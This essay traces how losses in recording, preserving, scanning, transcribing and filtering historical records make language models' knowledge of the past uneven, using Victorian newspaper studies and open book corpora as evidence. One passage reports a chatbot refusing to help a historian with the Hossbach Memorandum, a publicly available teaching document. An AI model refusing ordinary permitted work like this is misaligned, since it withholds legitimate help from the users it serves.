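# What uneven digitization of the historical record does to language models' knowledge and judgment

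## How records of the past become training text

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict which words come next by training on a very large body of text. What it can tell users about the past depends on what people wrote down and how much of that writing reached the model in machine-readable form. Much of it never does. Some records were burned, some sit in boxes that no archivist has opened, some became gibberish when scanned, and developers' filters removed others. These losses affect some languages, regions, periods and institutions more than others, and researchers have begun to study how this unevenness affects models' knowledge and judgment.

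Digitization is the middle step of this process. It turns a physical record into a digital image and, if someone also transcribes it, into machine-readable text. Losses that happen before or after digitization are easily blamed on it, so it helps to follow a record through the whole process.

### From event to training corpus

Before an event can become training text, somebody has to record it. Clerks, priests, journalists and tax collectors decide what to write down, usually without thinking about later readers. Where people passed on knowledge by word of mouth, outsiders may have produced most of the written record. The historian Zaagsma notes in *Digital History and the Politics of Digitization* that new African states built their national archives mainly on the paperwork of colonial administrations, while indigenous knowledge lived on in oral traditions.

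The record then has to survive. Officials and archivists choose what to keep, and the US government's archive permanently keeps only 1 to 3 percent of federal records, according to NARA's *About the National Archives*. Fire, damp and reuse destroy other records. Medieval bookbinders, for example, cut up old parchment to stiffen new spines. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, estimated how much medieval heroic and chivalric fiction in six languages has been lost, with a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If many works survive in only one manuscript, many others have probably been lost entirely. With $f_1$ works surviving in exactly one manuscript and $f_2$ in exactly two, the number of lost works is at least about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. For English, $f_1 = 42$ and $f_2 = 8$ give roughly 110 lost works beside the 69 that survive, a survival rate of 38.6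 percent. The rate for Irish is 81.0 percent. Across all six languages, about 9 percent of the manuscripts survive. The method gives a minimum estimate of losses, so the true survival rates may be lower. English works had the lowest survival rate of the six languages, so a language's advantage at later steps need not begin with better survival.

Next, an archivist has to catalogue the record, or nobody will know to look for it. A 2017 survey that Zaagsma cites found that European heritage institutions had entered, on average, 58 percent of their collections in a database. *The Living Library* (2026) notes in its account of a presidential library's collections that backlogs grow as new material arrives. Cataloguers also choose the words that describe a record. The Dutch National Archives hold papers that military intelligence gathered from Indonesians during their war of independence, and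 the inventory still lists some of them under "Republican gangs, terror, sabotage".

Libraries, archives, their funders and technology companies decide what to scan. They weigh fragility, demand, research value, copyright, cost and national prestige, and they choose from collections from which earlier archivists had already discarded material. AI developers also scan books themselves. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bought millions of print books, often used copies. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Buying books can add only published works that are still sold, so it leaves out unpublished records such as court registers.

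Transcription comes next, mostly by optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of a page into text. OCR errors vary with typeface, script, language and the condition of the paper, and handwriting needs separate recognition software. Whoever runs the scanning project chooses the software and how much correction to pay for. Older OCR tends to produce visible garbage. Newer systems that combine vision and language can make a subtler mistake that *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) calls "over-historicization", in which the software outputs characters that suit the period but do not appear on the page. The survey also found that Black newspapers are underrepresented in OCR benchmarks, which makes failures on them harder to notice.

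A transcribed text may still be unavailable. Rights holders, archives and governments decide whether outsiders can access it. Zaagsma gives the example of books that Google scanned but shows only in snippets, or not at all, for copyright reasons.

Finally, a developer chooses what goes into the training corpus, the text from which a model learns. At Anthropic, the court found, engineers checked which languages the books were in, what subjects they covered and whether the writers were famous, then copied the subsets they thought best. For larger collections, developers use quality filters, which are automatic rules or classifiers that select the text to keep. *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed German text, includes a large amount of OCR output. Its builders removed any text that software rated less than 65 percent likely to be mainly German, along with passages under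 32 tokens (a token is the unit a model reads, usually a word or part of one). They also screened for odd capitals, broken words and too many special characters. These rules are sensible, but they can exclude a badly printed newspaper regardless of what it reports.

Classifiers select text that resembles examples their developers chose as good. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reconstructs the filter for Google's PaLM model. Developers trained that filter to distinguish Wikipedia, selected web pages and books from a general crawl of the web. Filters of this type may discard good writing in dialect or colloquial language, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025). Smaller languages have a further problem because developers usually tune both language detectors and quality filters for languages with far more digital text, according to *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for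 Latvian* (2026).

One collection has passed through most of these steps. As British colonies approached independence, officials destroyed or removed papers that might embarrass Britain, in what was called "Operation Legacy", as *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire's Past* (2025) recounts. Some 20,000 files went to Britain, and the government denied having them until a case brought by Kenyan veterans forced an admission in 2011. Readers could consult them in London from 2012, with many pages redacted or files still closed. In 2023, the National Archives' *Digitising FCO 141 records* announced a programme to produce more than 2 million scans over 5 to 10 years, starting with Africa. But Banton (2023), in *A 'legacy of suspicion'*, reported that the archive, citing data protection, would send each country its own copies and put none online. Kenya received its share, 2,658 files in 307,164 images,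 on hard drives in December 2024, according to Nation's *Britain returns archival data to Kenya*. Britain added a server and computers for public access the next year, as Muia (2025) reported in *UK hands over digital tech to National Archives*. Under the plan Banton describes, a developer gathering text from the open web would find none of these scans.

### How the losses multiply

Each step keeps a share of the records that passed the previous one, so the shares multiply. In an invented example, two regions each start with 1,000 records. In region A, 50 percent of the records are kept, 20 percent of those are scanned, 90 percent of the scans are transcribed legibly, and 80 percent of the transcripts pass developers' filters. In region B, the shares are 30, 2, 50 and 50 percent.

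| Records left after | Region A | Region B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 500 | 300 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Scanning | 100 | 6 | 17 to 1 |
| Legible transcription | 90 | 3 | 30 to 1 |
| Filtering | 72 | 1.5 | 48 to 1 |

Scanning accounts for a factor of 10. Each of the other three differences is less than two to one, but together they multiply to 4.8, and that gap would remain even if region B scanned as large a share of its records as region A. Raising region B's scanning rate to 20 percent would increase its total from 1.5 records to 15, while filters that kept the same share of transcripts from both regions would increase it only to 2.4.

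Multiplying the shares works only if each is a share of the records that reached that step, and published figures rarely meet this condition. The example also leaves out cataloguing and access, and it starts both regions with the same number of records, which overstates how much was written in places where few people could write.

### Older silences and newer ones

Historians and archivists had terms for such losses long before language models existed. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines *archival silence* as a gap in the historical record caused by missing or distorted documentation, whether or not anyone intended it. Here the term covers people and events that are missing because nobody wrote them down, or because nobody kept, catalogued or opened the record. The essay collection *Archival Silences* questions whether "silence" suits deliberate destruction and concealment,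 and the word may be too gentle for cases such as Operation Legacy.

The most influential account of how silences enter history comes from the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot's *Silencing the Past* (1995). It identifies four moments when this happens: when people make sources, assemble archives, retrieve facts to build narratives, and decide in retrospect what mattered. Trouillot treated these moments as tools for analysis and warned that they overlap in real time. For example, a clerk who already believes that an event is trivial will write less about it. The seven steps above are also tools for analysis, and they overlap in the same way.

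Trouillot also argued that silences differ in kind and need different remedies. In one chapter, he recovers the story of a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution, the uprising that ended slavery and French rule in what became Haiti. The evidence was already in known sources, and Trouillot only had to rearrange it. In another chapter, he asks why Western historians gave the revolution as a whole so little importance. He answers that contemporaries found it unthinkable even as it happened, so the sources they left already present it as insignificant. More scanning would fix neither silence, and it might reinforce the second by giving a model more pages from writers who could not take the revolution seriously.

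As a rough test, a gap in the record predates digitization if a historian with time and a travel budget could no longer find the material in a reading room. Otherwise, the gap comes from decisions about scanning, transcription, access or filtering, which someone could in principle reverse. Archivists faced the same choices about what to copy with microfilm in the 1930s. Digitization can also repair older damage. Zaagsma cites a Dutch project that brings together scanned records of slavery from the Netherlands, England, Guyana and Suriname, so that researchers don't have to visit each country.

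### How a model comes to know the past

Text in the corpus enters the model through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the text into tokens, and training on trillions of them adjusts the model's internal numbers to better predict each token from those before it. The model learns facts through this prediction, and a fact that appears in many documents leaves a stronger trace than one found in a single document. Parametric knowledge is what the model can then state without looking anything up.

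Developers may then select text again for further training. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained further on 100 billion tokens, about 5 billion of which its developers drew from a pool of 240 billion tokens of text from scientific PDFs. Post-training then shapes how a model answers, including its tone and which requests it declines. Its effects can look like gaps in the record. In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), the historian Waddington gave one chatbot a link to the Hossbach Memorandum, a Nuremberg exhibit about Hitler's war plans that undergraduates have read for decades. The chatbot replied that it lacked the capacity to help. The document is on a public Yale website, so missing digitization cannot explain the refusal. Post-training might explain it, as might separate software that screens the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

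Retrieval gives a model documents from the web or a database to use when it answers. It can make up for what the model learned poorly in training, but only with texts that someone has transcribed and made available to it. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) notes that transcription errors, often caused by typographic features such as elongated letters, carry through to the retrieval system.

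A model can learn about the contents of an unscanned archive from modern scholarship. Anthropic's library included academic papers and book reviews as well as books, according to the court. A model that has never seen a page of the Kenyan files can still have learned about the abuse they document, because three expert witnesses published their reports and many others have written about the case. But scholarship is uneven too. Banton observes that Westerners have done most of the research on the removed files, since few African scholars can afford long stays in London or the price of copies, and some cannot get visas. Scholarship also condenses its sources, so a model may learn a book's findings without the names, prices and local quarrels behind them.

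### What a gap can do to an answer

The most obvious result is that the model gives empty or vague answers on subjects about which it has little or no information. Users can at least see this and look elsewhere.

A wrong answer is worse when it sounds confident. Waddington asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938, and it named Julius Streicher, the publisher, as the author. Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. In the same session ChatGPT correctly pointed to a mention of the book in Goebbels's diary, but in a later session it denied that the mention existed, all in the same assured tone. The episode shows how such mistakes look to a user, though it doesn't show that a gap in the record caused them. Waddington caught them only through prior knowledge of the material.

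The third effect, a distorted sense of what is typical, can arise even when every statement is true. In the invented example, a model that learned from 72 records of region A and one or two of region B could describe each region accurately but still describe region A when someone asks about "village life". Waddington saw a similar effect in June 2025 when asking four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four gave detailed answers but left out Indigenous practice, which mainstream environmental scholarship covers extensively. A newer model did the same in March 2026. When Waddington pointed out the omission, the models supplied the missing content, so they had learned it but did not include it by default.

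Waddington traces the pattern to largely Western and Anglophone decisions about what to record, digitize and trust. That may well be right, but the evidence is one historian's sessions with finished products. Either a lopsided corpus or post-training that rewards the standard textbook reply would produce this omission. Telling the two apart requires an experiment that changes the training text and keeps the rest of the training fixed.

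## Which records have been scanned

How far digitization could have skewed what models learn depends on how much of the historical record archives have digitized and which records they left out. Many institutions don't publish the share of their holdings that they have digitized. Those that do may count pages, catalogue entries, newspaper titles or whole collections, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

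### How much is digital

The US National Archives holds more than 13 billion pages of paper records. Its strategic plan for 2022 to 2026 set a target of 500 million digitized pages in its online catalog by the end of September 2026. Meeting that target would put less than 4 percent of those pages online.

The UK's National Archives made about 2.5 million images in its own studio in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). That year it also took in about 1.2 million physical "pieces", which filled 5.4 kilometres of shelving. A piece is usually a whole file or volume, but the studio made only about two images for each one that arrived. Commercial partners scan much more, but a count of images doesn't show what share of the holdings they cover.

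Records of what smaller archives hold and have scanned are even less complete. The National Archives' *UK Archives Sector Survey 2025* (2025) received responses from 330 services, perhaps 10 to 20 percent of those in the country. On average, they had fully catalogued 55 percent of their collections and put full catalogues online for 41 percent. Another 21 percent had no list at all. The published results do not include the share digitized.

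The nearest thing to a British total comes from *Digital Collections Audit* (Gosling, McKenna and Cooper, 2022), which surveyed large museums, libraries and archives and received responses from 230 of the 264 approached. These institutions had nearly 146 million records of individual items, and 37 million of those records, about a quarter, came with an image or other digital media. This share covers only what the institutions had catalogued item by item, which may be much less than what they hold. Records also vary widely in how much material they represent. The Wellcome Collection, a London library and museum of medical history, reported 44 million images for 367,000 catalogue records, or about 120 images each. Around 10 percent of the institutions accounted for around 80 percent of the digital material.

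The 2017 survey that measured cataloguing also found that European institutions had digitized 22 percent of their collections on average. This figure averages the institutions' own estimates, so a small museum that has scanned everything can offset a national archive that has scanned almost nothing.

Comparable shares are hardest to find for archives in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Kenya's national archive now has scans of the files that Britain removed, but they cover a single collection. Nobody can calculate a share for Kenya without also knowing how much of the archive's other paper has been scanned.

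The figures for newspapers are better, though they still depend on how many pages are estimated to exist. The main British collection is the British Newspaper Archive, a subscription website run by the genealogy company Findmypast with the British Library. In July 2019, when the archive had just over 30 million pages, the British Library (2019) reported that 93 percent of its newspaper content remained undigitized. A year later, *Contextualizing Victorian Newspapers* (Beelen, Ahnert and colleagues, 2020) put the archive's 37 million pages at only about 6 percent of the estimated total. The scanned share seems to have fallen from 7 to 6 percent while the archive grew, because the first figure implies a total of roughly 430 million pages and the second more than 600 million. By 2025 the archive had passed 92 million pages, but it still covered less than 20 percent of the newspapers in the British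 Library, according to *Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025).

### Measuring what is missing from the Victorian press

The percentage of records scanned is a poor measure of bias, because 20 percent of newspapers would be an excellent sample if scanners had picked them at random. To find out how far the selection was from random, a researcher needs a list of everything that was available to scan, and no such list exists for most kinds of records.

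Digitized Victorian newspapers can be compared with a directory of the British press that Charles Mitchell published for advertisers from 1846. Each entry gave a newspaper's title, price, place and days of publication, and declared political allegiance. Researchers on Living with Machines, a British project on the history of industrialization, scanned the British Library's copies from 1846 to 1920 and turned the entries into data. They then matched the directories to the digitized newspapers, a method they call the "environmental scan". *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method using a small, early set of scans. *Whose news?* applied it to the British Newspaper Archive as it stood in 2021, with about 1,600 titles and 150 billion words from 1780 to 1920.

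The directories list about 120 political labels, partly because editors described themselves as they pleased. The *Morning Advertiser* in London gave five different ones within a few years. Beelen and colleagues reduced these to a handful of groups, chiefly Liberal, Conservative, Radical, Independent and Neutral. They then compared each group's share of the scanned titles with its share of a target distribution. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If $p_i$ is a group's share of the scanned titles, $q_i$ its share of the target, and $m_i$ the average of the two, then

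$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}\right].$$

If a collection is 10 percent Liberal and 90 percent Conservative and the target is an even split, the divergence is about 0.15.

The choice of target matters more than the formula. Under a proportional target, each group should have the same share of the scans as it has of the directories. A collection without a single Radical newspaper could then look almost unbiased, because there were so few of them, even though they claimed to speak for the working-class majority. An equal target gives every group the same share, which may be impossible to achieve with the newspapers that survive. The researchers therefore added a compromise that changes each group's count $c$ to $c/(N+kc)$ and then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Here $N$ is the total number of titles and $k$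 sets how strongly to favor small groups. With 900 titles in one group, 100 in another and $k=10$, a split of 90 to 10 becomes 64 to 36.

About 20 percent of British newspaper titles had been scanned by 2021. Liberal newspapers were over-represented for almost the whole period, with a share of the scans roughly 10 percentage points above their share of the press. Conservative newspapers were over-represented by less. Newspapers that kept out of party politics were under-represented, generally by around 5 points, with Neutral titles falling short mainly between 1850 and 1875 and Independent ones between 1875 and 1900. These two groups made up a third of all titles from 1860, so the scans alone make the Victorian press look more partisan than it was. Radical titles did not fall short of the proportional target, but they did fall short of the compromise target. That shortfall grew after the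 1870s, just as the press was reaching more readers, although the numbers are small enough to make this trend uncertain.

London titles were also less likely than provincial ones to have been scanned. The scanned share of all titles fell almost continuously from about 1860, because scanning did not keep up with the boom in new newspapers. The earlier conference paper, on provincial newspapers, found no Catholic voices among the scans.

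The evidence on price in *Whose news?* concerns the quality of transcription, not the selection of titles. The paper identified the words that best distinguished newspapers costing a penny or less from more expensive ones. Among the cheap papers' distinctive words, 38 percent were probably OCR errors, compared with less than 1 percent for the more expensive papers. Errors also made up 42.5 percent of the distinctive words for Liberal newspapers and 1.5 percent for Conservative ones. Poor paper and ink may be the reason. Liberal newspapers are overrepresented among the scans, but their text is worse, which a count of titles would not show.

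Which newspapers are missing seems to matter, because newspapers with different politics used different vocabulary. Distinctive words in Conservative newspapers included "gentry", "earl" and "diocese", while Liberal ones had "miners", "joiner" and "chapel". Neutral newspapers stood out for sport. The mix of digitized newspapers can also change unnoticed. *Contextualizing Victorian Newspapers* gives the example of Dorset, where the mix shifts from mostly Conservative to mostly Liberal, but a simple chart of the number of digitized words over time doesn't show it. A historian tracking a word through those scans might mistake the change in newspapers for a change in opinion.

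The directories are themselves incomplete. Living with Machines' *Digitising newspapers press directories to understand the landscape of historical newspapers* warns that short-lived newspapers and those supporting votes for women were especially likely to be missing. Publishers also had a reason to exaggerate their circulation. The directories don't record how many issues each newspaper printed, so the comparison counts titles, and a struggling weekly counts as much as a major daily.

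Within these limits, the study shows a skew in the digitized text available. It can't show whether this affects language models, because it didn't examine any. Much of the archive requires a subscription, and a developer who obtained the text might filter it heavily or combine it with a much larger amount of modern web text. Beelen and colleagues expect models trained on such collections to perpetuate their imbalances. This is plausible, but testing it would require a different kind of study.

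### Why some records are scanned first

Whoever pays for scanning has a large say in what gets scanned. Beelen and colleagues sorted newspaper titles by when they were digitized to track how the political skew changed. JISC, a publicly funded body, led the early scanning, which covered about two million pages between 2004 and 2009. Curators wanted serious, long-running newspapers from different regions, and these tended to be partisan. After about a third of the titles had been scanned, selection shifted sharply toward Neutral newspapers, and the overall skew shrank. The researchers connect this shift with a move from academic users to people researching local and family history. If they are right, commercial demand made the collection more politically representative, though the only evidence is that the two changes happened at about the same time.

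Most archives can't afford to scan much themselves. Of the 278 services that reported a budget in the 2025 UK survey, 31 percent had £10,000 a year or less, and the median service had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. In discussions that Gosling and colleagues held with smaller museums and archives, participants constantly mentioned a shortage of time and money, and most gave even cataloguing a low priority. Such institutions depend on grants, or on a company that sees a market for their records, to pay for scanning.

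Family history is the clearest market for scanned records. The genealogy company Ancestry has scanned more than 22 million images from the service records of British military personnel. The National Archives itself made 2.5 million images of all kinds last year. Freedom of information requests to The National Archives rose by 308 percent between 2022 and 2024, after the Ministry of Defence began to transfer these service records. Records that name millions of ordinary people attract this kind of investment more easily than records such as the minutes of a drainage board.

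Commercial scanning also tends to put records behind a paywall. Fourteen institutions in the 2022 audit reported a total of 5.3 million records available only behind one, and the national archive had 42 percent of them. A family historian can subscribe for a month to read these records, but a program that gathers text from the open web normally can't reach them.

Earlier microfilming also affects which records have been scanned. Many British newspapers were scanned from microfilm rather than from the original paper. Film is cheaper and safer to scan than brittle newsprint, so titles that librarians chose to film decades ago had an advantage when digitization began. Handwritten papers lack this advantage, are harder to transcribe, and may need repair before they can be photographed.

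Some of the most important handwritten records are also far from the people they concern. The National Archives in London holds papers of the Company of Merchants Trading to Africa from 1750 to 1820, including registers of enslaved people, letters and legal testimonies. These were so sparsely catalogued that a recent project added 4,800 descriptions. A researcher in Ghana or Jamaica can't ask a local archive to scan them, because the decision belongs to The National Archives. It acknowledges in its *Strategy 2025–2030* that access to its holdings is "too often constrained by physical location and cost".

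Privacy rules restrict access to more recent material. Ancestry will publish only the military files that are open to the public, and the archive can also close previously open information. A panel handled 530 such cases in 2025. These rules protect living people, but they can also keep a scan from readers outside the archive for years.

Copyright creates the sharpest divide between nineteenth- and twentieth-century records. In the United States, works published up to 1930 are now out of copyright, while most British works are protected until 70 years after the author's death. A library can put a novel from 1880 online without asking anyone, but for one from 1960 it usually needs permission from a rights holder who may be impossible to trace. In the British Newspaper Archive, the number of scanned titles drops after 1900 faster than the number of titles in print, and Beelen and colleagues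 suggest copyright as one reason. When Thackeray (2014) looked for mass-market British newspapers of the early twentieth century, the *Sunday Pictorial*, one of the largest, had no digital presence. Open collections can therefore be richer on the 1880s than on the 1950s, even though far more text survives from the 1950s. The gap varies by country because national rules differ.

### Google and the AI companies

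Google Books is probably the largest selection of texts ever made for scanning. Google announced its library project in 2004 with five partners: Harvard, Stanford, the University of Michigan, Oxford and the New York Public Library. By 2019 it had digitized more than 40 million books in over 400 languages. Google's engineers had estimated in 2010 that the world contained about 130 million different books. The scanned books would be about 30 percent of that total, a far higher share than archives report for unpublished records, though the two counts come from different years and may define a book differently.

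Google mostly scanned books its partner libraries already owned, which generations of librarians at wealthy research universities had chosen. A book that no partner library had bought was unlikely to be scanned, however many people had read it. In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) pointed out that the collection resembles a library with one copy of each book, so an obscure treatise carries as much weight as a bestseller. They also found that scientific writing took up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century. A researcher who treats the collection's word counts as a record of popular culture is partly measuring what academic libraries bought.

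Authors sued Google for scanning their books, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Google could lawfully scan the books, make them searchable and show snippets. Partner libraries received copies of the scans, and Harvard has since released out-of-copyright books from its share for training AI.

AI companies now scan books themselves. According to the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". It then bought millions of print books, cut them up and scanned them. The judge held that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning a purchased book to replace the paper copy, but did not extend this to the pirated copies the company kept in its library.

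This weakens the usual link between what the public can read and what a model can learn. A library that scans a history book from 1975 may have to keep the file closed, while an AI company can buy a used copy for a few dollars, scan it and train on it without showing the text to anyone. The companies' collections may therefore have a much smaller twentieth-century gap than open collections do, at least for published books in the languages that used-book dealers stock. Outsiders cannot tell how much smaller, because the ruling gives no breakdown by date, language or country. The ruling is also one district court's decision, and other judges may disagree.

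### Historians follow the scans

Scanning also changes which sources historians use. In *Illusionary Order* (2013), the Canadian historian Ian Milligan counted newspaper citations in history dissertations. The 67 dissertations from 1998 cited the *Toronto Star* 74 times. The 69 from 2010, after a searchable version of the newspaper had come online, cited it 753 times.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a new interest in Toronto, and a few enthusiastic students could account for many of the citations. Still, a tenfold rise is hard to explain without the database. Milligan worried that historians rarely mentioned using it. They cited the newspaper as if they had read the print edition, so readers couldn't know that faulty OCR might have hidden relevant articles from a keyword search.

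In *The Transnational and the Text-Searchable* (2016), Lara Putnam, a historian of Latin America and the Caribbean, warns that full-text search lets scholars write about places they barely know, using whatever happens to be searchable. Historians who wanted to follow a person across borders used to have to travel to the places involved, and they learned a good deal about each place along the way. Now they can find a mention in a foreign newspaper within seconds. Putnam values the discoveries this allows, but people who left few traces in digitized print are overlooked, and the ease of searching makes their absence harder to notice. Zaagsma likewise describes research as increasingly favoring what is available online.

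Digitization does not always change which sources scholars use, however. Hobbs, in *The deleterious dominance of The Times in nineteenth-century scholarship*, found that historians still relied heavily on one London newspaper even after provincial newspapers had come online, and so exaggerated the importance of London's dailies. Habit and prestige evidently influence historians' choice of sources too.

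These habits matter for language models because modern scholarship is one way a model can learn about unscanned records. If historians increasingly work from scans, fewer of them will publish what unscanned records contain. A model's training data will then lack both the records themselves and later books and articles about them.

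## What training corpora contain

Most leading developers keep their training corpora private. A few groups publish theirs, so outsiders can count the languages and decades in them and read the rules used to select the text.

### A million books from Harvard

In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 Harvard volumes scanned by Google. The text contains about 242 billion tokens, and all the volumes appear to be out of copyright. Most of the paper's statistics cover a slightly larger set of 1,075,899 volumes, some without text, but the researchers believe the released books largely reflect the whole.

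English accounts for 43.8 percent of the tokens, German for 17.3 percent and French for 14.0 percent. Italian, Latin and Spanish follow with 2 to 4 percent each, while Arabic and Japanese have about 0.3 percent each. Harvard's catalogue lists more volumes in Icelandic (2,340) than in Japanese (1,850), and no language of sub-Saharan Africa is among the 30 most common.

The token counts depend on software that labels each short passage by language, and some of the labels are plainly wrong. It labeled 539 million tokens as Nigerian Pidgin and more tokens as Scots than as Portuguese. It also labeled 652 million tokens as Interlingua, a constructed language that dates from 1951, though few books in the collection are that recent. Such errors barely change the count for English, but for a language with only a few million tokens, mislabeled tokens could outnumber the genuine ones.

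About 60 percent of the collection's volumes are known to date from 1820 to 1920, which is 89 percent of those that Cargnelutti and colleagues could date. They could date only 68 percent of the collection, partly because they excluded periodicals, whose catalogue dates usually cover the whole run. The collection has 131,338 volumes from 1900 to 1909 but only 3,274 from the 1950s, a 40-to-1 difference that is probably due mostly to copyright.

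Literature and language make up 24 percent of the volumes, law 13 percent, philosophy, psychology and religion 12 percent, and science 11 percent. The category for world history and the history of Europe, Asia, Africa and Australia has only 0.7 percent, but that figure is doubtful. A classifier assigned the subjects from titles, authors and other catalogue details. It learned this history category from a single catalogue heading, "World history", so it could easily have put a history of France or Nigeria elsewhere. The classifier matched existing catalogue subjects in 978 of 1,000 test cases, but that doesn't show that it sorted the other books correctly.

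The OCR scores well on average, with 88 out of 100 on both Google's own quality measure and OCRoscope, a tool that checks how many short snippets of a text software can still recognize as the language of the whole. But the two scores differ by about 10 points for books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, and Cargnelutti and colleagues could not fully explain why. A developer who sets a minimum score would therefore keep a different mix of periods depending on which tool they used. Tables, graphs and sheet music often came out as nonsense. The researchers also produced a cleaned version of the text, with broken words rejoined and some page numbers removed, but only for the five most common languages.

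### Common Corpus and the open data paradox

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger open collection assembled at the Paris company PleIAs. The collection has about 2 trillion tokens, including computer code, scientific papers and government documents. The largest part, "Open Culture", has 886 billion tokens from digitized books and newspapers, many of them from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

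Langlais and colleagues say they collected this material only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, although it also includes newspapers from New Zealand's national library. English and French subsets make up about three quarters of it. American newspapers contribute 199 billion tokens, Latin books 27 billion, and Arabic books 0.3 billion. The corpus as a whole is also unbalanced, with more Maltese than Chinese, most likely because the EU publishes its laws in Maltese.

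Copyright rules also shape the collection. If the researchers couldn't establish when an author died, they generally needed a safe cut-off date, and for several European subsets they kept only titles published before 1884. The American newspapers run to 1963. A model trained on this corpus could learn about the Spanish-American War of 1898 from American newspapers of the time, but not from the corpus's Spanish books, which predate the war.

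Very little of Common Corpus seems to be in the web text that most developers rely on. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest web domains in FineWeb, a corpus of English web pages with about 15 trillion tokens. Less than 2 percent of the pages and 1 percent of the domain names overlapped. They use the term "open data paradox" to describe how major sources of free text are hard to find online and even rarer in the leading training corpora. One reason is that web crawlers mostly collect web pages, while libraries and scientific archives often store full texts as PDFs or bulk downloads, so a crawler may get the abstract of a paper and miss the paper. However, the comparison could have missed copies of the same works on other sites, and it didn't include FineWeb's smaller domains.

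### How small a share old text may be

Langlais and colleagues list published training totals of 14 to 36 trillion tokens for recent models, including DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. The table shows what share of such a total each collection would supply if a developer used the whole collection once.

| Collection | Tokens | Share of 14 trillion | Share of 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books 1.0 | 242 billion | 1.7% | 0.7% |
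| Open Culture (part of Common Corpus) | 886 billion | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| All of Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion | 14.3% | 5.6% |

The shares are approximate because each developer's software splits text into tokens differently. The full Harvard collection contains between 248 and 312 billion tokens, depending on the software. The developers of those models may also have used none of these texts, or may have used other old books that they haven't disclosed.

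Most of the rest is web text, and Cargnelutti and colleagues observe that the vast majority of training data comes from the English-speaking web. Finding out which countries it comes from is harder. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, using clues in web addresses such as national domains. They succeeded for only 25.6 percent, since an address ending in .com usually doesn't indicate a country. Among pages that declared a country themselves, even the highest-confidence labels matched it only 41 percent of the time. Auditors can therefore estimate how much of this text is in Spanish much more confidently than how much comes from Bolivia.

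### What selection removes

Collections shrink quickly when developers filter them. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a corpus for a model that should know nothing of later events. They took Institutional Books, kept English text from 1700 to 1913, and cleaned it, which left about 53 billion of the 242 billion tokens. Keeping only English text removed more than half, and the date limits and cleaning removed about half of what remained. They added other sources for variety, but books still made up 97.7 percent of the finished corpus. Records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which preserve something close to ordinary speech, made up 0.07 percent.

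Corpus filters usually check language early. FineWeb keeps a page only if a classifier scores it at least 0.65 for English, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The pipeline in *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), which processes scanned books and papers, also keeps only English. An English-only rule would discard more than half the text in the Harvard books, regardless of its quality.

Scanned text then has to pass tests for OCR errors. *Data Darwinism Part I* drops any document in which more than half the characters are garbled. A stricter limit on whole documents could discard good text, as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) found with a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. It checked for signs of damage such as digits attached to letters or long words without vowels. These checks flagged 1.83 percent of words in the scanned text and 0.26 percent in a clean comparison set, so real errors affected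 about 1.57 percent. No document was mostly noise, and *Wieszcz-XIX* removed bad lines instead of whole documents. The document with the highest rate of flagged words, 77 percent, was in the clean set, so a limit based on these signs could have discarded it while keeping every bad scan.

Developers can also measure the same scan in different ways. Langlais and colleagues ran OCRoscope on a badly scanned passage from a French newspaper of 1793 and got a score of 59 percent, while the French national library's estimate for the whole document was 85 percent. The correction model they offer for badly damaged text sometimes rewrites it instead of restoring it, so a fluent sentence in a corpus may be partly the model's guess at what an old newspaper printed.

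Some filters remove pages that OCR software transcribed correctly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a classifier that discards such pages if they contain little self-contained information, as indexes and bare reference lists do, to avoid using computing power on them. This makes sense for most purposes, but a muster roll or a list of enslaved people on a plantation also looks like a bare list, and it may be the only surviving record of many of the people it names. The classifier might keep such pages, but nothing in its stated purpose favors keeping them.

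Rules designed for web pages can exclude old books because of their format. *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor to FineWeb, limits documents to 100,000 words. The average Harvard volume has about 231,000 tokens, which is well over 100,000 words of English, so it would be excluded unless someone had split it first. FineWeb2 also limits the share of lines that end without punctuation, and raw OCR can exceed that limit because it usually breaks lines where the printer did, in the middle of sentences. Developers who set out to use scanned books can adjust these rules, but a library's raw OCR found in an ordinary web crawl would have to pass them unchanged.

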